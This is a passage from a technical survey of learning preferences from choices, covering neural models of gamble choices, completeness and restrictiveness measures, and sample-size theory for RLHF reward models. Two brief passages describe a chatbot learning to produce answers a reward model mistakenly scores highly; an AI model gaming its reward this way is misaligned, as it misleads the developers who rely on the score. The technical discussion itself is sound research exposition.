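| Expected utility, any utility function | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, any utility and probability functions | 82.3% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.8% |
| Mixture of two utility and two probability functions | 84.2% |

The more flexible model classes needed more data but were more accurate in the end. Learned utility functions needed about a quarter of the data to beat every formula that economists and psychologists had proposed. BEAST was the most accurate model when data were scarce, but the unconstrained network overtook it as the dataset grew. Cumulative prospect theory, the modern version of prospect theory, did better than the older version with samples the size of earlier experiments but slightly worse with the full dataset.

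The last class in the table comes from studying where simpler theories failed. Its network uses the properties of both gambles to weight two utility functions and two ways of distorting probabilities. It predicted shares as well as the unconstrained network did and needed less data.

Peterson and colleagues conclude that people value a gamble differently depending on the alternative. If so, the most accurate model doesn't contain a preference in the usual sense, since it doesn't give each gamble its own value. But the simpler classes also assume that the probability of choosing a gamble depends only on the two gambles' values, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Some of the largest failures of expected utility involved pairs in which every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other. People may choose the better gamble almost every time because the comparison is easy, even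 if the difference in value is small. One-score models failed in the same way on the car buyer who always chose a much more economical car, although her ranking of the cars never changed.

It can also be hard to extract a simple rule from a network that predicts well. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, give the example of a buyer who accepts an option if it has enough of the attributes on some unknown list. A computer can quickly find weights that fit the choices if each attribute can have any weight. But requiring each weight to be 0 or 1, which would show which attributes are on the list, makes the problem NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that always works. Collecting more choices wouldn't solve this, because the obstacle is computing time.

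In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games. The network predicted people's moves more accurately than the leading theories of strategic behavior.

### Completeness: how much of the predictable variation a model captures

A mean squared error of 0.01 is hard to interpret without knowing the lowest achievable error. If 60% of a population would take gamble A and the analyst observes one choice from each of 16 people, the observed share is typically off by 12 percentage points. Even a model that predicts the true share exactly would then have a mean squared error of 0.015.

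The economists Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang, with co-authors, proposed a measure called completeness that allows for this. It is

(error of guessing − error of the model) / (error of guessing − error of a perfect model).

If guessing has an error of 0.045, a perfect model 0.005 and the analyst's model 0.009, completeness is 0.036/0.040, or 90%.

*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) uses completeness to evaluate a model called BEAST-GB. The model is a sum of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones, rather than a neural network. Its inputs include the gambles' descriptions, BEAST's prediction, and other quantities that BEAST's assumptions suggest are important, such as how likely one gamble is to give a better outcome than the other. The detailed results here come from the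 preprint, which Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) first posted under nearly the same title and last updated in 2024.

The model won a 2018 competition in which the organizers released data on 210 problems and tested the entries on 60 others. They drew the 60 problems and collected the answers months after announcing the competition, so nobody could have tuned a model to them. All but one of the 20 entries used some psychological theory. The table compares BEAST-GB with the original BEAST on that competition's data, on choices13k, and on HAB22, a collection of 15 earlier experiments.

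| Test data | BEAST | BEAST-GB |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 competition | 88.9% complete | 92.6% complete |
| choices13k | 65.8% complete | 96.2% complete |
| HAB22 | 36% complete | 94.8% complete |

Completeness depends on the problems as well as the theory, so BEAST has excellent completeness on one dataset and poor completeness on another. It underestimates how much the answers in HAB22 differ from what average payoffs would suggest, but it still ranks the problems in roughly the right order. BEAST-GB can correct the bias and keep the order. A version of cumulative prospect theory was 93.8% complete on HAB22, so machine learning added only one percentage point to the best existing theory.

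On choices13k, BEAST-GB had an error of 0.0111 after training on 176 problems, while the unconstrained network of Peterson and colleagues had an error of 0.0113 after training on about 9,000. Plonsky and colleagues attribute BEAST-GB's smaller data requirement to psychological theory. This is plausible for such a small training set, since removing BEAST's prediction made the model much worse.

Theory explains less of BEAST-GB's advantage over the network when both models have all the training data. Removing every input derived from BEAST raised BEAST-GB's error only from 0.0084 to 0.0092, leaving about three-quarters of its lead. That remaining lead may come from the decision trees or from simple inputs such as the difference in average payoffs. The network is also not the strongest possible competitor, since the best one in Bourgin and colleagues' tests had an error of 0.0091, although on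 a larger version of the dataset.

BEAST-GB also did well on experiments it hadn't seen. After training on 14 of the 15 experiments in HAB22, it was 85% complete on the remaining one, on average. For problems that appeared in several experiments, its predictions had 10% less error than predictions based on the choice shares of other groups of people facing exactly the same problem. A share from one experiment includes the chance variation of a small sample, while the model averages over many problems.

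### Restrictiveness: how much the model could have fitted

A model that can fit any pattern will also fit the true one, so high completeness is more impressive in a model that rules a lot out. Fudenberg, Liang and their co-authors measure how much a model rules out by its restrictiveness. The analyst generates random patterns of behavior, perhaps requiring only that people prefer more money to less, and fits the model to each one. Restrictiveness is the average error of these fits divided by the average error of a simple benchmark, such as guessing. It is 0 for a model that fits every pattern perfectly and 1 for a model that never does better than the benchmark.

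For example, suppose we offer Ines a shorter commute at ten different prices per minute and replace her answers with coin flips. The best-fitting weight on commuting time mispredicts 2.9 of the ten answers on average, whereas guessing mispredicts 5, so the one-weight class has a restrictiveness of 0.58. Restrictiveness is 0.25 with two questions and 0.85 with 100, although the VC dimension is 1 in all three cases. With coin-flip answers like these, restrictiveness equals 1 minus the Rademacher complexity.

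Restrictiveness also depends on which questions the analyst asks. Max–min expected utility can fit any answers to the three bets A, B and C discussed earlier, so its restrictiveness on them is 0. If we replace B with the average of A and C, one of the eight patterns of answers becomes impossible, and restrictiveness rises to 0.08. An editor could therefore use restrictiveness to judge a particular questionnaire, whereas the theory's infinite VC dimension shows only that there are questionnaires of every length for which it can fit any answers.

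Neither measure can show that a network will predict well. A network that can memorize the training problems has a restrictiveness of about 0 on them, so the analyst has to measure its completeness on new problems.

### Language models trained on choices

Centaur, described in *Nature* in 2025, is much larger than any of these networks. As the news site heise online reported, its developers started with Meta's Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, and trained it further on more than 10 million decisions from psychology experiments. The decisions come from about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The developers aimed to predict behavior in any experiment that a researcher can describe in words.

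Centaur has about 7,000 weights for every decision in that dataset, so a VC bound would be useless. But its training started from a language model that had already learned from an enormous amount of text, much as Bourgin and colleagues' network first learned from choices simulated by BEAST. This makes it hard to say how many choices Centaur needed. The text may include descriptions of the same kinds of experiments and their results, which would help Centaur predict well even if 10 million choices alone weren't enough to learn how people decide.

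### Training networks to be economically consistent

Economic theory can also restrict what a network learns. In *RUM-NN*, Bagheri, Ghasri and Barlow (2025) built a network that has to follow random utility maximization. It draws a random term for each option's utility, finds the option with the highest total utility, and repeats this many times to estimate the choice probabilities. Its simplest form reproduces the multinomial logit, and the network did better on two sets of travel choices when the researchers relaxed the logit's assumptions. Like any random utility model, it can't represent the decoy effect.

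In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) put the theory into the training data instead. They started with Chronos-2, an Amazon model with about 120 million weights that forecasts time series, and simulated 50,000 shoppers who each make 50 purchases. For each purchase, the program draws a random bundle that uses up the budget, and draws again if the bundle would violate GARP, the condition that revealed preferences contain no contradictory cycle. Afriat's theorem implies that purchases satisfying GARP could come from a very wide range of utility functions, so the analysts don't have to choose a formula. They trained the model on these purchases by adjusting a number of weights equal to only 1% to 2% of its total.

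The test used data from an experiment in which 154 people divided a budget among three goods at 50 different sets of prices. The model was given each person's first 35 choices and predicted later ones. After extra training that used none of these real choices, the average distance between the predicted and actual bundles fell from 20.5 to 14.1 for the next choice, and from 16.8 to 13.9 over the next ten.

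The experiment doesn't show that GARP itself caused the improvement. The simulated shoppers always spend their whole budget, and on average they spend a third of it on each good, so they buy less of a good when its price rises. The model could have learned both patterns from random purchases that violate GARP. To separate the effects, Aguiar and Kashaev would have needed to train another copy on the same random bundles without rejecting any, and they don't report such a test.

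Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP over all 50 choices. Training on consistent purchases still improved the ten-choice forecasts for 121 people and worsened them for 33, so a theory that is false for most people can be a useful starting point. More consistent people were easier to predict on average, but Aguiar and Kashaev found that the relationship was too weak to identify in advance whose choices the original model would predict better.

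Aguiar and Kashaev contrast their method with Andrews's *Revealed rationality* (2026), which penalizes a model during training when its predictions violate GARP. The penalty uses an index of the largest share of each budget that the analyst can count without the revealed preferences contradicting each other. This index averaged 0.87 for the people in the experiment, where 1 means complete consistency. Aguiar and Kashaev object that the index is sensitive to how an experiment measures choices, and that the analyst has to decide how large to make the penalty. A penalty that is too small will have little effect, while a very large one will make the model predict consistent purchases for everyone, including people like the 134 in this experiment whose choices violated GARP.

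## How many comparisons does a language model's reward model need?

AI developers use people's choices between answers to improve chatbots. They collect these comparisons, train a network called a reward model to score answers in line with them, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments of chatbot answers. Asked who the South African president is, one language model named Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources. The person preferred the second answer. Training fits the reward model's scores to such judgments by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model. Each comparison adds a penalty of minus the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the person's actual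 choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

The developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. They usually also penalize it for moving too far from its earlier behavior, because it could otherwise learn to produce answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

### Scores that are weighted sums

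Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. The language model turns a question and an answer into a list of numbers, called features, and a final layer, the head, computes a score as a weighted sum of them. If the developers train only the head, the difference between two answers' scores is a weighted sum of the differences in their features, and fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression. Liu and colleagues list 768 features for the smallest version of GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

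Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in 2023 that, with d features and n comparisons, the typical error in the gap falls like √(d/n). When the answers are nearly tied and n is much larger than d, the standard formula for logistic regression gives an error of about 2√(d/n). The table shows how many comparisons this implies. An error of 0.5 changes a 50% chance to 62%, and an error of 0.1 changes it to 52.5%.

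| Features | Comparisons for an error of 0.5 | Comparisons for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 12,300 | 307,000 |
| 4,096 | 65,500 | 1.6 million |
| 12,288 | 197,000 | 4.9 million |

These errors are averages over pairs like those in the training data. If two answers differ in a way that the training pairs rarely do, the error in the estimated difference between their rewards can be much larger.

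When developers train the whole network, d no longer describes the model class, so the general bounds use the class's covering number or Rademacher complexity instead. Researchers extended the linear results to neural networks in 2025, but any useful bound needs a strong assumption about the scores. If the analyst assumes only that the score doesn't change too steeply with any of 4,096 features, the number of comparisons needed for an error of r grows like (1/r)^4,098. Halving the error would multiply the comparisons needed by a 1,234-digit number. The bound can be much lower if the score depends on only a few combinations of the features.

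### When do comparisons fit the Bradley–Terry model?

All of this assumes the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) ask which datasets the model can fit in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* For the model to fit, the odds of preferring one answer to another must equal the ratio of the two answers' weights for each question, as in the multinomial logit. The odds of preferring A to B and B to C therefore determine the odds of preferring A to C.

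One way to guarantee this is to draw the preferred and rejected answers independently. For example, a developer might take every preferred answer from a strong language model and every rejected one from a weak model. The correct score of an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the preferred answers to its frequency among the rejected ones. An answer that is three times as common among the preferred answers scores ln 3, or about 1.1. The reward model learns whatever distinguishes the two sources, so if the strong model writes longer answers, length will raise the score.

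In ordinary preference data, the preferred and rejected answers are strongly dependent even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. If a person compares two answers from the same chatbot and the preferred one is poor, the rejected one was probably even worse. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that strong dependence is a sign that the model may be wrong, but their theorem shows only that some other dataset, with independent answers, would have the same preference probabilities. Checking the odds around loops of three answers is a more direct test, although real datasets rarely compare the same answers often enough to do this.

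If the data don't fit the model, training with unlimited comparisons converges on the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this closeness as the average extra penalty from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so the result depends on which pairs the developers collect. In the example of the three songs, the listener compared each pair equally often and made each choice 70% of the time, but the fitted probabilities were 64%, 64% and 76%. If she had compared A with C ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted probabilities would have been 61%, 61% and 71%.

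Pukdee and colleagues tested this with simulated data on 16 items. They altered the preference probabilities so that no set of scores could fit them exactly, but kept the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores the same. The table compares networks trained on the original data with those trained on the altered data.

| Comparisons | Error in scores, original | Error in scores, altered | Error in probabilities, original | Error in probabilities, altered |
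|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 2,048 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The scores approach the same target in both cases, but the probabilities stay much further from the truth in the altered data. More comparisons can't remove the error that comes from the model.

### Margin and connectivity

A reward model can have inaccurate scores and still put most answers in the right order. It reverses a pair only if its error in the difference between the two answers' scores is larger than the true difference, called the margin. Suppose 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 1, and the average squared error in the difference is 0.04. At most 4% of pairs can have an error of 1 or more, so the model orders at least 86% of pairs correctly.

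Pukdee and colleagues use this argument to bound accuracy. If the model class contains the true scores, then with high probability the share of test pairs in the right order is at least

(share of pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × complexity / (k² × connectivity),

for whichever k makes this largest. D is a constant, and the complexity term is the Rademacher complexity plus an allowance for chance that falls like 1/√n.

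Connectivity measures how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter in the test. To calculate it, we find the two score functions in the class that disagree least on the training pairs relative to their disagreement on the test answers. For a fixed list of items, connectivity reduces to the eigenvalue λ₂ of the comparison graph. For weighted sums of features, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix.

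For example, suppose a score depends only on correctness and politeness. Every training pair has one correct and one incorrect answer, but just 1% of pairs also differ in politeness. If the test pairs always differ in both, the training pairs vary in politeness a hundredth as much as the test pairs do. The developers would need 100 times as many comparisons to learn the weight on politeness as precisely as the weight on correctness. If no training pair differed in politeness, connectivity would be zero and no number of comparisons would be enough.

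As the chatbot learns through optimization to produce high-scoring answers, its answers may start to differ from one another in ways that the answers in the original pairs didn't. The reward model could then make large errors on the new answers, even if it is highly accurate on held-out pairs from the original data.

The general bound is looser than the one for linear scores. Its limit on the squared error falls like 1/√n, so halving the error itself takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times under the √(d/n) rate. The constant D also grows quickly with the largest score the class allows, because nearly certain choices contain little information about the size of a gap.

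In simulations, Pukdee and colleagues found that spreading the scores out evenly, without changing their order, made the order easier to learn, especially from small samples. They also varied the rejected answers from mostly very bad to mostly very good. Both extremes had low connectivity and low accuracy. Raising the connectivity didn't improve accuracy when the margins were too small.

### Ten thousand pairs from four datasets

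To test the theory on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained four linear heads on the features of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, each with 10,000 pairs from one dataset. They tested the heads on pairs from UltraFeedback, a broad collection of instructions and answers. Another reward model, Skywork, labeled the test pairs.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
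|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasize safety, so they cover the test comparisons less well than SHP does. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that connectivity helps explain why SHP gives higher accuracy despite its smaller margins. They attribute UltraFeedback's even higher accuracy to its combination of large margins and fairly high connectivity.

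Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of margin and connectivity. UltraFeedback also benefits from drawing its training and test pairs from the same source. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity, but its accuracy is no lower.

The learned margins may also be a poor guide to the true ones. In the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 10.8 means a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer 99.998% of the time, but the head with that average margin agreed with the test labels only 74% of the time. Such large margins can arise when a model has many weights and little data. With 4,096 features, a linear head can usually fit just under 8,192 comparisons perfectly, even if the labels were decided by coin flips. Once the fit is perfect, scaling up the weights always reduces the training penalty.

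### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers often generate N answers to a question, have a person or a model choose the best one, and pair it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, ask what a reward model learns from such pairs and how large N should be.

They solve a simplified version exactly, in which the rejected answer is a fresh random one from the same chatbot. Write F for the share of the chatbot's answers that are no better than a given answer. If no single answer is common, the given answer's score is approximately (N − 1) × ln F plus a constant. The scores are in the correct order, but their sizes depend on how common better and worse answers are, not on how much better one answer is than another.

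With N at 4, an answer better than 90% of the others scores 1.8 points more than one better than 50%, which scores 4.8 points more than one better than 10%. With N at 16, the gaps are 8.8 and 24.1 points. The usual method never rejects the best answer, so scores would grow forever without a limit on their size. If the model class sets a limit, the scores approach those of the simplified version as N grows.

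Raising N increases every margin but makes the comparisons less varied, because the preferred answer is nearly always among the chatbot's very best. In the simplified version, the comparison graph approaches a star, with the best answer compared to all the others. If the rejected answer is the worst of N, the graph approaches a single line between the best and the worst. The star is less damaging because, as with the 100 songs, comparing one item with each of the others can work almost as well as comparing every pair. Connectivity therefore levels off at some positive value for a fixed list of answers. The accuracy bound assumes a fixed limit on scores, but the scores grow with N, so the bound alone isn't enough to choose the best N.

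As expected, a large N was better in simulations with little data, but from 8,192 comparisons onward, N = 2 did at least as well as any larger value. With 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

On UltraFeedback questions, a large N again helped when there were few pairs. With more pairs, a small N matched its accuracy but never exceeded it. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required 32,768 generated answers instead of 16,384. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small one when they are plentiful.

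The advice for scarce labels depends on how people find the best answer. A knockout tournament among 16 answers takes 15 comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues state that a simple tournament finds the best of N with at most log₂N comparisons, which is 4 for 16 answers, but that is the number of rounds. At 15 comparisons each, the 2,048 pairs would take 30,720 judgments, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs. A large N saves human effort only if people can pick the best of 16 at a glance, as they perhaps can with images. If they have to compare answers two at a time, developers would probably do better to keep all 15 results.

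Developers can also change which answers the chatbot generates. The margin between two answers grows with the share of generated answers that fall between them in quality, so mediocre answers can help separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, generating more low-scoring answers raised accuracy, but generating more high-scoring ones lowered it substantially.

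### Ratings or comparisons?

Some datasets give each answer a numerical rating. Developers can fit a reward model to the ratings themselves or to the differences between ratings of answers to the same question. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) works out when each method is better. It assumes that a rating is the sum of a score from the model class, an adjustment that is the same for every answer to a question, and noise. The adjustment might arise because raters are harsher on some topics.

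Taking differences cancels the adjustment. If the developers instead fit the ratings directly, using a class that can't represent the adjustment, some error may remain however much data they collect. For linear scores, the rest of the squared error falls mainly like d/n under both methods, where n is the total number of ratings. Its square root therefore falls mainly like √(d/n), the same rate as for comparisons.

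Taking differences between ratings can also discard useful information. Suppose the score is an unknown weight times a single feature, which equals 2 for 1% of answers and 1 for the rest. With no adjustment, every rating gives an estimate of the weight. The difference between two ratings depends on the weight only if exactly one of the two answers has the value 2, which happens in about 2% of pairs.

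Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 questions with 1,000 generated answers each, using ratings from three existing reward models. They trained linear heads on 800 questions and measured how far the chosen answers fell short of the best available. Differences did significantly better for all three reward models once each question had at least 64 rated answers. With 512 rated answers per question, differences reduced this shortfall by 10% to 24%.

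At that point there were 409,600 ratings, enough to form about 105 million pairs. The bounds depend on the number of ratings and questions, so the extra pairs don't count as independent data. For a finite class of score functions, part of the error bound can be reduced only by adding questions, not by adding answers to the same questions. The results are for squared errors, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same tradeoff holds for the Bradley–Terry model.

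### Finding a good answer without learning the whole reward

A chatbot that generates several answers and shows one of them only needs to pick a good answer, which doesn't require an accurate score for every answer. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies this problem for rewards that label each answer good or bad. The training data include these labels for k generated answers to each question. The learner must then pick a good answer from k new ones, given that each has at least some fixed chance of being good.

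Hanneke and colleagues define the alignment dimension of a reward class as the largest number of answer pairs, each with two answers to the same question, for which the class allows every choice of which answer in each pair is good and which is bad. The definition resembles the VC dimension but doesn't count disagreements about whether both answers in a pair are good. They prove that the task is learnable, whatever the distribution of questions, if and only if the alignment dimension is finite.

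This dimension can be 0 even when the VC dimension is infinite. Suppose every question has a cautious answer and a bold one. The cautious answer is always good, and the bold one may be good or bad, with no pattern across questions, so no amount of data on other questions shows whether a new bold answer is good. The learner still needs no training data, because it can pick the cautious answer whenever the chatbot generates it. If the chatbot generates many answers and all of them are the bold one, the bold answer is almost certainly good, because that many answers should include a good one.

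The general method learns to tell which of two answers is good when the other is bad, then compares all k answers with each other and picks the one with the most wins. If every such comparison is right, each good answer beats all the bad ones. A bad answer can beat only other bad answers, so it can't have the most wins. For alignment dimension d, the number of training questions that suffices is of order

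k² (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

leaving out logarithmic factors. The k² appears because there are about k²/2 comparisons and any of them could go wrong.

If each answer has a 20% chance of being good and ε is 5%, k must be at least 19. If d is 10 and δ is 5%, the formula gives about 94,000 questions. The true requirement could be far lower, since the paper's lower bound is only d/(4k²), which is less than one question here. The alignment dimension therefore determines whether a class is learnable, but the bounds are too far apart to determine the sample size. The result also requires every answer to be correctly labeled good or bad, and Hanneke and colleagues leave learning from preferences between answers as an open problem.

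### Is it easier to learn a reward than a policy?

Developers could also skip the reward model and train the chatbot to imitate good answers. The chatbot would then have to learn the demonstrator's policy, which gives the probability of each answer to each question. A math problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ only in wording. An imitator has to learn how often the demonstrator uses each one, while a reward function only has to separate correct solutions from incorrect ones.

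Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) express this as a comparison of sample sizes in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. Suppose there are 1,000 questions with five correct answers each, and a demonstrator picks at random from a non-empty subset of each question's correct answers. A single reward function then allows 31^1,000 different demonstrators, a number whose natural logarithm is about 3,400. The number of samples the imitator needs grows with this logarithm, even though the single reward function leaves nothing to learn about which answers are correct.

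Joshi and colleagues give a method that needs on the order of ln|R|/ε samples when the demonstrator always answers correctly, where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. This number doesn't depend on how many correct answers each question has. Under the same assumption, any policy class can be replaced by a reward class that is no larger. When demonstrators make mistakes, the number of samples needed can grow like 1/ε².

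Maximum likelihood, the usual way to train an imitator, can fail when only the reward class is small. The data also contain only correct answers, so even a reward function that accepts every answer would fit them. Joshi and colleagues' method therefore has to choose answers that do well under all the reward functions that remain plausible.

The advantage disappears if every question has exactly one correct answer, because the reward function then determines the policy. It may also disappear when both classes are large neural networks. Joshi and colleagues count 32 bits per weight, so a reward model with a billion weights has a ln|R| of up to 22 billion. With ε at 10%, the bound is about 220 billion demonstrations, and it would be the same for a policy network of that size. Developers benefit from the simpler reward only if the reward class is smaller than the policy class or the training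 method favors simple reward functions.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) also argues that rewards can be simpler to learn than policies. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative to training a separate reward model, trains the chatbot directly on comparisons. It calculates the scores from the chatbot's own probabilities, so the policy network also defines the reward class.

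### Measured accuracy and the bounds

The experiments with linear heads needed far less data than the worst-case theory suggests. A head with 4,096 weights has a VC dimension of up to 4,096. The head Pukdee and colleagues trained on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs was right 82.2% of the time, so it was within 18 percentage points of the best possible head. For that accuracy, the bound for noisy choices gives about 130,000 comparisons, ignoring its constant factor. In the best-of-N experiments, training was already effective with 2,048 pairs, half the number of weights.

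The bound must hold even when all 4,096 features matter equally and are unrelated to each other. A language model's features probably overlap a great deal, and a few combinations of them may contain most of the information about quality. As with Centaur, the count of comparisons also leaves out the text the language model had already learned from.

The error also fell more slowly than the √(d/n) rule predicts. In the simulation with 16 items, raising the number of comparisons from 2,048 to 131,072 should have cut the error in the scores by a factor of 8, but it fell by a factor of 1.9 on the original data and 2.9 on the altered data. Much of the difference arises because the error was already low with 2,048 comparisons. For the 240 free scores (15 for each of 16 contexts), the formula predicts an error of about 0.5 with that many comparisons. The actual error was only about 0.2, partly because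 the network could only produce scores between −1 and 1. With 131,072 comparisons, the formula predicts an error of 0.06, and the actual error was 0.07 to 0.10.

Developers can estimate how many comparisons they need by training on increasing fractions of those they have and measuring accuracy on answers like those the finished chatbot will give. If accuracy has leveled off, more pairs of the same kind will add little, but pairs that differ in new ways might still help. This approach is more reliable than using the bounds or the experiments above. The bounds overstate the error from small samples, and the test labels in the experiments with real questions came from another reward model, which may be easier to imitate than people are.

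## What is recovered when the assumed model of the chooser is wrong?

When accuracy levels off as the data grow, the remaining error may come from chance in the choices, which no model can predict, from the model class, or from both. Learning theorists call the gap between the truth and the best model in the class the approximation error, and the gap between that best model and the one the analyst fits the estimation error. More data reduce only the estimation error. A richer class usually lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error.

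### A small wrong class and a large right one

Suppose a letting site covers 20 neighborhoods and wants to predict how often renters take the closer of two apartments over the cheaper one. The true share is 60% in ten neighborhoods and 40% in the other ten. A small class assumes one share for the whole city, and a large class lets each neighborhood have its own. If the site observes n choices, spread evenly across the neighborhoods, the average squared errors are

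small class: 0.01 + 0.24/n

large class: 20 × 0.24/n.

The 0.01 is the approximation error, because the best single share, 50%, is wrong by 10 percentage points everywhere (0.1² = 0.01). The terms with n are estimation error, and the 0.24 in them is the variance of a single choice (0.6 × 0.4).

| Choices | Typical error, small class | Typical error, large class |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.1 points | 21.9 points |
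| 200 | 10.6 points | 15.5 points |
| 460 | 10.3 points | 10.2 points |
| 1,000 | 10.1 points | 6.9 points |
| 10,000 | 10.0 points | 2.2 points |

The two curves cross at 456 choices. If the true shares were 55% and 45%, the small class would be less wrong and would stay ahead until about 1,900 choices. Similarly, the psychological model BEAST outperformed the unconstrained neural network on choices between gambles only while data were scarce.

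These curves measure how well models predict choices. To recover preferences, an analyst also needs the right account of how preferences lead to choices. If people usually follow their preferences, unsystematic mistakes don't prevent recovery given enough data, but systematic ones can make the analyst converge on the wrong preference. Allowing every possible way of choosing would eliminate the approximation error but make it impossible to infer the preference.

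### One behavior, opposite preferences

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number, as a utility function does for options. The planner, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes, turns the reward function into behavior. An observer sees only the behavior.

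Suppose Tom can run or watch television each evening and always watches television. If we ignore ties, he prefers one or the other, and there are four possible planners.

| Planner | If he prefers television | If he prefers running |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Watches | Runs |
| Anti-rational | Runs | Watches |
| Always television | Watches | Watches |
| Always running | Runs | Runs |

Four planners and two preferences make eight combinations, of which four fit Tom's behavior. He prefers television in two of those and running in the other two, so an observer who initially considers all eight equally likely learns nothing about his preference. The "always television" planner would fit his behavior even if he had no preference.

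Watching Tom in other situations wouldn't help. Every planner has an opposite, which treats each reward as if its sign were reversed. If we reverse both the planner and the reward, the behavior stays the same in every situation.

We might hope that the simplest explanation is the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. One more short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward, turns any such program into a description of the behavior. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behavior itself. Three absurd explanations come close to this limit:

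- The person has no goal, and the planner produces the observed behavior whatever the reward.
- The person is rational and gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do.
- The person is anti-rational and gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever they in fact do.

The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe the strength of each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part informally and call it a conjecture.

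Their results also allow program lengths to differ by a constant that depends on the programming language. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a ten-bit difference would make either Tom's true preference or its opposite about 1,000 times as likely as the other. Nothing guarantees that the true preference has the shorter program in the chosen language.

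### Assumptions about psychology

People often agree about what someone else wants, even when that person acts irrationally. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behavior. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions include a view of what counts as approximately rational. They hope that a few such assumptions would let an analyst infer the rest from data.

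Even the weak assumption that Tom usually does whichever activity he prefers can be enough to infer his preference. It rules out every model except the rational planner, under which he prefers television. But the assumption might be false, since Tom could prefer running and still give in to watching television every evening.

Psychologists can offer more specific assumptions. Suppose Tom doesn't go running, which would take 1 unit of effort now and bring a health benefit of b next month. If he values next month's benefits at half their size, his behavior shows only that b is less than 2. An analyst who thinks he values them at 99% would conclude that b is less than 1.01. If b is 1.9, the analyst will badly underestimate how much Tom cares about his health. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments by Chan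 and colleagues in which wrong models of behavior led to large errors in the inferred reward, and less wrong models led to smaller errors. Even an imperfect account of people's biases may therefore help an analyst.

An analyst could also learn Tom's planner from tasks where the reward is known, such as a game that pays him for each point. This assumes he makes the same kinds of mistakes in the game as at home. Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps and, according to Skalse and Abate, ran into significant practical difficulties.

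If Tom says he wishes he ran more, that is evidence he prefers running, as long as we assume he is sincere and knows his own mind. An anti-rational Tom might report the opposite of what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people's judgments of their own values change with the order of the questions. Still, stated reasons and choices depend on different assumptions, so an analyst can use each to check the other.

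### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns which actions bring the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from sequences of actions. The analyst describes the environment as a set of states and the probability that each action in a state leads to each next state. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, which is called exponential discounting. A policy gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

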